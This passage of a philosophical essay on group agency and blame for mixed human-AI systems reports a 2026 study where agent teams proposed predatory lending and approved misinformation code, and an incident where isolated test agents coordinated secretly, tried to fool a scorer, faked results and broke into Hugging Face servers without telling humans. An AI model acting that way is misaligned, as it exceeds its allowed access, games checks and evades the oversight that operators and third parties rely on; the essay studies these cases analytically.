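This solves a puzzle about such systems. When researchers used the usual method to analyse the actor and the critic separately, they found that neither had an incentive to influence the state of the world, here the supplier's price. Yet the system as a whole seems to have one. In the simple model it does, because one agent chooses actions for the sake of the reward. If we extended Ward and colleagues' definition of intention to that model, we could say the pair intended the price cut. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that existing causal definitions of intention don't formally cover groups, so this extension would need its own defence.

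A shared goal doesn't by itself turn two agents into one. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, so treating the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction when they stay at 0. The one-agent model works if each agent expects the other to adapt to its choice. Two sub-agents both told to save money could get stuck in the same way unless the orchestrator coordinates them.

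### What fixed rules rule out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. The first is that each part of the group follows a fixed rule, which stays the same however the rules elsewhere in the system change. The second is that every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model. The third is that the simple model keeps all the distinctions between the inputs on which the supposed agent acts.

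A thermostat, for example, always responds to temperature by the same rule. If an electrician rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold, while an agent that wanted warmth would change its strategy. Under these conditions, a thermostat isn't an agent, and neither is a system of a hundred connected thermostats. The condition about inputs matters because a model that treats different inputs as the same can make a fixed rule look as though it had changed.

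### How the voting rule matters

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, to test whether a decision procedure can make a group behave more like one agent. Each citizen had preferences about their own country's pollution and the world's, and each country set its pollution level by vote. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to derive a country's preferences from its citizens', and tested it on another 500.

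They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the level with the highest total benefit to them. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn at random decides for the country. The baseline was a prediction that pollution would stay where it was before the change.

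| Voting rule | Average error of the one-agent model | Average error of the baseline | Improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The citizens were the same throughout, so the differences come from the voting rule, which supports Held's point about decision methods. The success of median voting is more informative than the success of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, because a country in this simulation is mathematically guaranteed to be exactly like a single agent under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, but there was no such guarantee for median voting.

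In the random dictator case, whoever decides has perfectly coherent preferences, so the country acts on someone's goal each time. The one-agent model fails because that goal depends on who is drawn. Similarly, an orchestrator that let a randomly chosen reviewer decide each contract could get sensible decisions every time without the system having a consistent standard for contracts. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say that they chose simplicity over realism.

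### Three ways to build the purchasing system

They also suggest applying their framework to teams of language-model agents, but they have not done so yet. We can only reason about what the tests would probably show for the purchasing system, and that depends on how the company builds it.

| Design | Decision structure | Beliefs and goals of the whole | Does a one-agent model predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
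| Fixed pipeline | The same roles in the same order every time | Documents pass from step to step, but the overall goal is only in the operator's specification | Only in the conditions its designers expected |
| Orchestrator with persistent memory and goals | Lasting roles and approval rules | Supplier records and a savings target that outlast each purchase | Probably, if it finds new ways to reach the target |
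| Team assembled at run time across vendors | Temporary roles, plus each vendor's own instructions | Little beyond the current task | Perhaps during the task, but this is hard to check |

A fixed pipeline might have one sub-agent to collect quotations, a second to negotiate and a third to check the contract. If a supplier offered a large discount for a change in box size, a pipeline with no step for box sizes would miss it, but an agent trying to cut costs would accept. If all the steps follow fixed rules, the result about thermostats applies. Whether a language model follows fixed rules depends on how we model it. Its weights may stay the same, but it may bargain differently after reading that suppliers have changed their terms, and we could call this a new strategy. The negotiating sub-agent might then notice the discount even though the pipeline has no way to use it, so a part can be more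 of an agent than the whole.

The orchestrator with persistent memory and goals is the best candidate for a group agent. To test whether it is one, the company could have the supplier refuse every discount and see whether the system tries other suppliers or cheaper materials. It could also swap in another vendor's negotiator and see whether the system still gets close to the 10% target. If it does, the target explains the outcome better than any one sub-agent's habits do.

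But the same results would fit a system in which only the orchestrator is an agent and the sub-agents are its tools. The vote can help distinguish the two cases. If the orchestrator can overrule the reviewers whenever it disagrees with them, a model of the orchestrator alone should predict the decisions as well as a model of the whole group. If the vote is binding and the company sometimes signs contracts that the orchestrator would have rejected, we need the model of the whole group. Anthropic's research system, which its lead agent directs, looks more like an agent with tools.

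For a team assembled at run time, the vendors' instructions may pull in different directions. One sub-agent may push for the lowest price while another tries to finish quickly to save computing costs. Different aims don't rule out a collective agent in the causal account, and Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as a possible example. The trouble is that the company can't see the other vendors' instructions, and the same team may never work together again, so it would be hard to run enough tests. Such a team also fails the requirement about commitments. If it promised the supplier not to bluff next time, it would no longer exist when the time came, and the company would have to keep the promise. (Experiments on groups of AI agents can still show whether a group behaves differently from its members, whatever we decide to call it.)

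### Is the manager a member or a user?

The manager might use the system from outside, as she would use a thermostat, or she might belong to a mixed group of humans and AI agents. On French's account, this depends on her place in the decision structure. If no contract counts as approved without her signature, she has a role in making the decision. On the causal account, it depends on whether we can predict the system's decisions equally well without her. If she approves every request without reading it, we probably can, and her role is a formality. If she sends contracts back and the orchestrator changes its approach as a result, predictions that leave her out will sometimes be wrong.

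Her company is also a candidate for agency, and a more familiar one. It could give the orchestrator a place in its decision structure, as it does a purchasing department. The contract could then be the company's act even if the AI components do not form an agent. The negotiating sub-agent is harder to place because another vendor built it and wrote some of its instructions, which makes it more like an outside contractor than an employee. Whether the invented bid was also the company's act would depend on the company's policies. A company that requires real quotations and checks messages for them can more plausibly call the lie a departure from its decisions than one that rewards savings and never asks how they were achieved.

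The manager can share responsibility for what a group agent does whether or not she is a member. In *Group Responsibility*, List says that individuals may be responsible if they knowingly and voluntarily carry out the group's decisions, authorise them, or design how the group works. He counts regulators, who are usually outsiders, among those who may authorise a group's conduct. Whoever chose the premise-based procedure for the reviewers had a design role, and the manager had an authorising role when she signed. If the system were a group agent that could understand moral reasons, it could also be a candidate for blame, but the manager would still have to answer for her own part.

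## How do groups of AI agents behave compared with their members?

The company that runs the purchasing system needs to know how it will behave, whether or not the system counts as an agent. Testing each component separately is the easiest check, but an experiment and an incident, both from 2026, suggest that the company shouldn't count on the results to hold for the whole system. The orchestrator, the negotiator and the three reviewers might each refuse to deceive a supplier when tested alone, yet deceive one when working together and fail to catch each other's mistakes.

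### The same tasks, alone and in a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to both single agents and teams of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1.

In ten of the tasks, the team was a consultancy writing a proposal for a client. Managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final text. The researchers based each scenario on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so the tempting solution was always something that a regulator had called unlawful. One client was a regional bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans.

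The other two tasks were to write software. A project manager divided up the work, and the programming agents approved each other's code. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. No program could do as well as possible on both the business goal and the ethical one.

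A language model graded the proposals on six business criteria, such as innovation and cost savings, and eight ethical criteria that the researchers adapted from Claude's constitution, such as dignity and discrimination. To grade the software, the researchers ran each program on new data and measured either views and misinformation or costs and missed cases of sepsis. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. To give the single agents a fair chance, they gave a single consultant the list of roles and had it simulate a discussion among those roles before writing, and they gave a single programmer more iterations than a team member.

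The results could differ widely, as in the bank example. In a blog post with the same title, Shen, Zhu and colleagues report that a single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending. It instead proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health, and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, along with a compliance plan to minimise regulators' attention. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

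The table gives the average difference in score between teams and single agents for Opus 4.1 and for Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agents' work. A plus sign means the teams scored higher.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten scenarios) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
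| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in the consultancy and the hospital. In the news task, both became more careful, but the teams remained just as far behind. Better members therefore narrowed the gap in some tasks but not others, and nobody could have predicted which by testing the members alone.

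Refusals explain only part of the ethics gap between single agents and teams for Opus 4.1. A single agent that refuses to write a proposal gets a perfect ethics score, and single agents refused more often. In a team, if some agents refused, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, the gap shrank only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale.

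The grader could also have been biased towards cautious language. To check this, the researchers had people rate 74 proposals by what they would do if someone carried them out. The raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the grader gave 0.85 and 0.42. So the grader made the gap look somewhat larger than people thought it was, but it did not invent it. (The raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics.)

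The gap also depends on who built the model. Teams of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generally did no worse on ethics than a single GPT-4.1, which already scored low. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did worse on business as a team than alone because its agents couldn't reliably send emails in the right format.

### How the ethics got lost

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong, and give two explanations. The first is how the teams divided the work. A manager split the client's problem into smaller tasks, and whatever the manager left out of a task tended to disappear from the work. The manager's wish for honest dealing could get lost this way too. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those who searched the web or projected revenues usually just did their jobs. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics explicitly.

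The second explanation is that agents who noticed a problem failed to stop the others. In the consultancy, agents working on their own tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then left the senders out of later emails. In the news task, one programming agent wrote a script that would recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had itself designed a more balanced method, but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer can make things worse, because each agent assumes that ethics is someone else's job.

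Each of the three reviewing sub-agents could be capable of recognising a dishonest negotiation and still approve the contract, because checking the negotiation was not part of its task. An orchestrator that receives only results could also pass on false reports that tasks were finished, like those in *Agents of Chaos*, the test by Shapira and colleagues.

Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat groups and groups with random connections, and found that the structure had only a small effect. The number of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more. Simple review steps did not close the gap either. The two explanations come mostly from reading transcripts, so they are plausible but unproven.

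The tasks were also simulations, so no bank received the proposal and no human partner at the consultancy could read it and object. Shen and colleagues chose scenarios in which doing wrong brings a benefit, so their results don't show how often a team would do wrong in ordinary business, where many requests involve no such conflict. Their ethics score for proposals measures how well a text fits rules that Anthropic published, and someone with other moral views might score the same text differently. The experiment still shows that the same model can turn down a scheme when it works alone and propose one when it works in a team.

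### A message board with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents did real damage during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by using one particular weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

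The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

Many of the agents had a task that was unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed with each other. The agents that talked to each other were therefore mostly ones that were stuck, not a typical sample of the agents in the test.

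On July 8, one agent concluded that its task could not be solved and left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. The agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and the new agent took over as the main organiser. It divided hundreds of agents among several projects, most of them meant to make a fraudulent solution look genuine to the program that scored the test. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on, and 9 of the 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that began with this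 organiser. No operator had started this delegation chain, and no human had given the organiser any authority over the other agents.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. The next day, agents gained access to the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other work to join in. The organiser of the earlier projects sent some assignments, but other agents led the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. METR could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

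The agents developed rules under which they could claim a job, ask others to wait or veto a plan. One agent wanted to replace a shared file belonging to an agent that had gone silent, so it announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. Another gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan. Even so, some agents overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another.

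Many agents also accepted losses for the sake of the others, the opposite of what we would expect if each agent only wanted to pass its own task. Some projects needed experiments that would probably ruin the task of whoever ran them, so the organiser had certain agents recruit volunteers, especially among agents with little budget left. When one volunteer hesitated to give up its remaining budget, a recruiter reminded it that it had promised and that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer apparently agreed to go ahead.

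### What the agents wrote about their reasons

METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason for joining. Ninety-seven were trying to learn how the scoring program worked or to get access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 were seeking credentials or shared infrastructure, 25 were following an assignment, and 21 were trying to help the other agents. Often they had no clear idea how the attack would achieve their aims.

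METR found strong evidence that the agents often recognised that what they were doing was not what OpenAI intended, and it found no agent that thought the attack was part of its task. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this agent was receptive to a reason to stop but did not react to it. It is harder to say whether the agent recognised the reason as a moral one, since a rule about scope may be only an instruction.

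Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some time, over 90% joined the attack. METR describes only a few that held back:

- One recognised that another agent was attacking Hugging Face, called this malicious and stayed out.
- One stopped short of restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but went on using credentials it had no right to.
- One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from an account that it had no right to use. Another agent vetoed this as a manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. To judge by its name, the agent that cast the veto was the same one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

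The last case shows that one agent's objection could change what another did. But no agent used a veto to stop the whole attack, at least in the cases that METR reports. No agent told a human, either. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six, none of which did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others wrote that they saw no way to do it. A few reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

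The transcripts behind these findings were so long that METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found errors in their work and noticed that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. It could not rule out that its AI readers had misled it. The counts of reasons are therefore rough, but the number of messages is more reliable because METR could check it against the board. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked results. The agents in those transcripts seem to have faked them to fool the scoring program, and METR found little sign that they were trying to fool people.

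### One mistake, hundreds of agents

Almost everything the agents did after the first few hours depended on a false belief. They had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving their tasks, but they concluded from a published paper about the test that a second check would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up this check, and METR believes the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the check and attacked another company in the process.

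About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and they relied on the same paper. They had similar ideas and misconceptions. Two of them, for example, thought of a personal mailbox within hours of each other, apparently independently. Agreement among such agents is weak evidence that they are right. If 1,200 people from different backgrounds had discussed the question, somebody might have tried submitting a flag.

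The same problem affects majority votes. Suppose each of the three reviewing sub-agents has a 10% chance of missing a flaw in a contract. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two miss it is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 3%. If the reviewers are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 10%. For real copies, it would probably be somewhere in between, because sampling and different instructions make their answers differ. The company could lower the risk by using models from different developers, if those models don't tend to miss the same flaws.

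### Was it training or evaluation, and what did staff know?

The attack happened during an evaluation, as OpenAI said in its first announcement on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026) and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR also traced the agents involved to ExploitGym. Earlier events explain why accounts differ on whether the agents were being trained or tested. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the models that got onto the internet in late May as "in testing", but OpenAI's technical report places the first improvised messages, from earlier that month, in training runs. METR also dates the use of such message boards in training to May.

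The model seems to have acquired the habit during training. OpenAI teaches its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to using channels of their own. In some training runs, models also received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment, which made them more likely to do it again. During one run that contributed to the internal model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common. OpenAI had unintentionally strengthened tendencies that then appeared in the July evaluation.

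OpenAI's staff had several warnings. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights a warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using an improvised message board, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and made changes. They let the evaluations resume on July 7, and the new message board appeared a day later.

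According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board in early July, or did not see why it mattered, even though staff had identified such a board on June 27. Similarly, in the simulated consultancy, some agents recognised a problem but the agents who made the decision didn't hear about it. OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

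We have only OpenAI's word for most of this timeline. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal starting date, but says that nearly all its data came from July 7 or later. It did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards or its response had been adequate. (What the incident could mean in law is a separate matter.)

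### From an internal test to a customer's system

A company that buys AI agents from OpenAI shouldn't expect them to behave like the ones in July. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public model, but in the test it ran without the filters and instructions that customers' versions have. Some agents also had far larger reasoning budgets than any customer can buy, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board.

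OpenAI tried to measure how much these differences matter. In preliminary experiments, models were less than 1% as likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the software and instructions of Codex, its coding product. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These are a company's early results about its own product, but they show that the test conditions made a large difference.

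Even a low rate of misbehavior adds up over many agents, as it did for the sub-agent that lied in one negotiation out of 200. Agents can also prompt each other to act. In July, a single message started the board, and the agents that answered it might never have tried to contact other agents on their own. The average agent's behavior can therefore be a poor guide to how a group behaves when its members imitate each other. Most customers run far fewer agents than OpenAI did, and may not give them a place to leave each other messages. But customers do give agents impossible tasks, usually by accident, and a 10% saving on packaging may be one of them.

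The incident can show that current models are able to organise themselves in this way, and that some will do so without being asked, but not how often customers' agents do it. Somebody would have to examine the records of customers' own systems to find that out.

### What testing the members can reveal

The experiment by Shen and colleagues answers the company's question fairly directly for Opus 4.1. Anyone who had tested the model alone on the bank's request would have expected an ethical proposal from the team, and would have been wrong. The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without a message board. It also seems to have worked differently, because at least some agents had the tendency before they found each other. On May 8, a single agent with an impossible spreadsheet task had already tried to break out of its environment. The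 board gave the agents capabilities that, in METR's judgement, even an agent with a very long time to work would probably have lacked. It also gave them a new excuse, that the others were doing it too.

We therefore can't predict how a group will behave from tests of its members in isolation, because those tests include no messages from other agents. If we knew how each agent would respond to the others' messages, we could in principle work out what they would all do together. The members' actions still explain what the group did, since every ignored email and every decision to join the attack appears in the record of some particular agent. A group also isn't an agent just because it behaves differently from its members. That depends on whether we can predict its behavior by treating it as one agent pursuing a goal.

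If the vendor shows the packaging company that the negotiating sub-agent was honest in a thousand separate tests, the company learns something about the sub-agent but much less about its own purchasing system. It would learn more by testing the whole system, with the orchestrator's real instructions and all three reviewers, on an invented supplier who hesitates over the price.

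## Can a mixed group of humans and AI be blameworthy?

Suppose the company runs that test and finds that the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the manager together behave like one agent that pursues savings and lies when a supplier hesitates. That would be evidence of a mixed group agent. But an agent can pursue a goal without being able to tell that some ways of pursuing it are wrong. A dog that steals a sausage, for example, acts on its goals, but few people think it is guilty of anything.

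### List's three conditions

List sets three conditions for being "fit to be held responsible". The entity must be a moral agent, by which he means an intentional agent that can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgments. It must have the information it needs to make those judgments, or have reasonable access to that information. It must also have the freedom and control that its choices require. List treats these conditions as sufficient as well as necessary, so an entity that meets them doesn't also need a body or feelings.

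On his view, companies can meet the first two conditions fairly easily. A company can adopt a procedure that checks whether a plan is permissible and stops it if it isn't, and it can learn about the effects of its actions as well as an individual can. The control condition is harder to meet. The group must have been able to choose otherwise, and its own intentional state must have made the difference to what it did. An action caused by a fluke among the group's parts doesn't meet this condition, just as an arm spasm isn't a person's choice.

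The company's signature on the packaging contract passes this test because the company would not have signed if the vote had gone the other way. The invented bid is harder to classify. If the negotiating sub-agent would have sent it whatever the company's policy on honesty, that policy made no difference. But the company's goal of saving 10% may well have made a difference, so the message may not have been wholly involuntary on the company's part.

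None of the conditions mentions human members. List sees no conceptual reason why future robots couldn't meet them. He extends this to AI systems generally in a later article (quoted in Altehenger and Menges, *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, 2024), though he sees "significant technical challenges". He claims only that this is possible. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any existing AI technology meets the bar for moral agency as an individual.

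### Humans in the right places

A mixed group may not have to wait for AI to improve, because it already has members who understand right and wrong. The Oxford philosopher David Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (2024), asks when that is enough. He considers Boeing plausibly culpable for deceiving US regulators about the 737 MAX 8, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. He then imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents do much of the work of engineers, managers and quality inspectors. His reasoning goes like this:

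1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters.
2. A group can grasp moral matters through its members, just as Boeing builds planes through its members.
3. AI agents, now and in the near future, lack this grasp, so a mixed group has to get it from its human members.
4. An agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could have brought its moral grasp to bear on that act.
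5. A mixed group can do so only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.
6. A mixed group whose humans are in the wrong places is therefore not culpable, however badly it acts.

The packaging case shows why the fourth step matters. The sub-agent had the information about the lie, and the manager had the moral understanding. A group agent that includes both is no better placed to avoid the lie than its members were if nothing connects the information to the understanding, even though the group may seem to meet every condition for blame. Similarly, a company isn't culpable for its sub-agents' messages just because it employs a conscientious accountant who never sees them.

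Storrs-Fox left it to later work to specify exactly which roles humans must fill. He gave a talk on the question in July 2025, listed in the agenda of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025). His website's *Peer-Reviewed Publications* page includes a paper on group agency and AI that is still under revision.

A mixed group is more plausibly culpable for a lie if a human member could have prevented it, for example by writing a rule or reading the messages. The group would then be culpable if the manager could have stopped false bids with one line in her instructions, but not if the orchestrator would have dropped that line. If culpability instead required a human to have approved every message, almost no mixed group would be culpable for anything its AI members do quickly. It would also be implausible to require only that a human could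 have written a rule against lying, since almost every mixed group would meet that condition, even one whose sub-agents ignore such rules.

The Hugging Face attack would divide similarly if we assume that OpenAI and its agents form a mixed group. By OpenAI's account, its staff let the evaluations resume after the warnings in early July, so the group could apply moral understanding to that decision. No human helped choose the commands that the agents ran on Hugging Face's servers a few days later. Whether the group could be culpable for those commands depends on whether the staff's power to stop the whole evaluation counts as an appropriate role in each command.

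One could also question the third step. A company can build a plane that none of its members could build alone, so perhaps a group can understand a moral question that none of its members understands. One sub-agent might detect false statements in a message, another might predict who would suffer from them, and a third might block the message. List's first condition seems to allow this, since it requires only judgments about right and wrong that guide the group. Storrs-Fox could answer that a company still needs members who can rivet and weld, and that detecting false statements is not even a small part of moral understanding. To settle this, we would need to know whether moral understanding consists of such abilities or requires something more.

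### Why not blame only the humans?

Storrs-Fox argues that the humans in a mixed group often don't form a group agent of their own that we could blame instead, even if they supply the moral understanding. For example, the left-handed employees of a company don't form a group agent, because they have no goals as a group and coordinate only as part of the whole company. They still wouldn't form one if AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees. The mixed group might then be the only group agent that we could hold responsible.

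This reply works best for a company that has had AI agents in most of its roles from the start. The packaging company's directors, by contrast, probably met, set policies and hired people long before anyone installed an orchestrator, so the company's human members may already form a group agent. If so, we could blame that group for adopting the purchasing system, and we would not need to count the AI components as members of any group agent. This is consistent with Storrs-Fox's claim, which is only that many possible mixed groups contain no human-only group agent.

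It might also seem enough to blame people one by one. Storrs-Fox objects that each person's culpability may be very small even when the harm is enormous. His example is the UK's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known and serious risk. Many doctors, managers and politicians contributed, under pressure and with different degrees of understanding. He thinks that only the group, the British state, was fully culpable. (How blame divides among the people involved is a further question.)

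### Can an engineered agent be responsible?

Some philosophers think that an agent's past can excuse it even if it now has every ability that responsibility requires. Alfred Mele tells a story about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann lives for her work. Beth cares about many other things, until her dean secretly hires brainwashers who replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann for the same reasons. Historicists hold that Beth isn't responsible for any wrong that her new values lead her to do, because of how she acquired them (Collins and de Haan, 2023, *Group Responsibility and Historicism*). Structuralists hold that only her psychology at the time of the act matters.

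Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, apply Mele's approach to robots. They argue that a robot would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, even if it had all the capacities of a moral agent, because engineers decide what it is like. They also reject the idea that a robot could be partially responsible as a member of a hybrid group, arguing that this too would require it to be a moral agent. Storrs-Fox can accept this, because he blames the whole group and gives the AI members no share. But Hakli and Mäkelä also argue that humans and robots can't form a hybrid group that is morally responsible, which directly conflicts with his view.

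How much an engineered past excuses depends on which historical principle we accept. A new sub-agent is less like Beth than like Suzie, an imaginary woman whom a god creates as a healthy thirty-year-old with false memories of a normal life. She has some values that she can't give up at will. Collins and de Haan compare three principles:

- Mele's principle excuses people whose long-standing values someone else has suddenly replaced. It gives no verdict on Suzie, who had no earlier values to lose.
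- Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers allow an agent's first values to come from outside, unless those values prevent it from being responsible later. Any later changes must come about under the agent's own deliberative control.
- Michael McKenna requires that an agent has had the opportunity to assess and endorse any value it can't give up. Suzie has had no such opportunity, so he does not hold her responsible.

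A sub-agent whose training fixed its values would probably fail McKenna's test from the start. Under Haji and Cuypers's principle, it might pass at first and then fail after an update, because the vendor's engineers changed its values without any deliberation on its part. Fischer and Ravizza's historical requirement is that a responsible agent must have come to see itself as an agent and as an appropriate target of reactions such as resentment. A sub-agent could write that it sees itself this way, but that alone would be weak evidence that it does.

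Historical conditions also raise problems when applied to companies, because founders and regulators can fix a company's decision procedure, structure and basic purpose, and the company can't always change them. Collins and de Haan give four cases, inspired by real ones, in which they think we should hold an organisation responsible even though the three principles would excuse it. In the first, an organisation has prioritised worker safety for many years, after long reflection. It then goes into involuntary administration through no fault of its own, and outsiders change how it makes decisions, which resembles what the brainwashers did to Beth.

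Collins and de Haan conclude that we must stop holding such organisations responsible, give up historicism or revise it. They revise it by adding two conditions meant to accommodate organisations. They look for principles that treat individuals and groups alike, and if they are right to do so, having been designed can't be enough to excuse an agent. But they assume that their organisations understand moral reasons, so their argument doesn't apply to a sub-agent that lacks this understanding.

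Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility*, excuses machines from moral responsibility but makes an exception for companies. A machine's designers determine the beliefs and desires behind its choices, so it is like a person under covert manipulation. Companies are not excused in this way because their actions depend on human persons. As AI components take over human roles in a mixed group, the group's actions depend less on people, so the exception should weaken. Courtenage allows that designers of future machines may set their goals so abstractly that the machines have enough freedom to be responsible.

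The company itself might also claim to be a victim of manipulation if the vendor changed the negotiating sub-agent without telling anyone. A group that had always dealt honestly would then lie because an outsider had altered one of its parts. But unlike Beth, who never gave the brainwashers access to her mind, the company chose a sub-agent that its vendor could change at any time. Its excuse would be better if it had tested each new version and found no problems.

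### Does blame require feelings?

List's conditions don't require consciousness. Stephanie Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, thinks they should. Philosophers use tests to show that a company has beliefs, goals and understanding, such as whether ascribing them explains its behaviour. Collins points out that if a company passes these tests, a sufficiently complex machine should too. Yet she thinks such machines are not blameworthy, so blame must require something the tests leave out.

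She suggests that it is something like sentience, the ability to have experiences, and collects three arguments for this. The first is that blame implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer. Robert Sparrow used this argument to deny that autonomous weapons could be responsible for war crimes. The second is that blame is meant to produce remorse, which machines don't feel. The third is that moving from blame to forgiveness depends on feelings that machines lack.

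Collins therefore adds a fourth condition, moral self-awareness, to List and Pettit's three. It is the ability to feel, not just register, that "I have done wrong" or "I am about to do wrong". A group has this awareness if a member feels it within and because of her role, while taking the group's point of view. If the supplier's complaint arrives and the manager, as the company's buyer, feels that "we cheated them", the awareness belongs to the company, even though she is the one who feels it. A sub-agent that writes the same sentence contributes nothing to this awareness if it has no experiences.

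This condition may be too easy to meet. A company run almost entirely by AI agents could meet it by employing one person to feel remorse on its behalf. To be blameworthy, the company would still need control under List and Pettit's conditions and, on Storrs-Fox's argument, a human whose moral understanding could affect the act. A complaints clerk who learns of every lie a month later would not meet Storrs-Fox's requirement, even if the clerk feels remorse for the company, because it is too late to help the company avoid lying.

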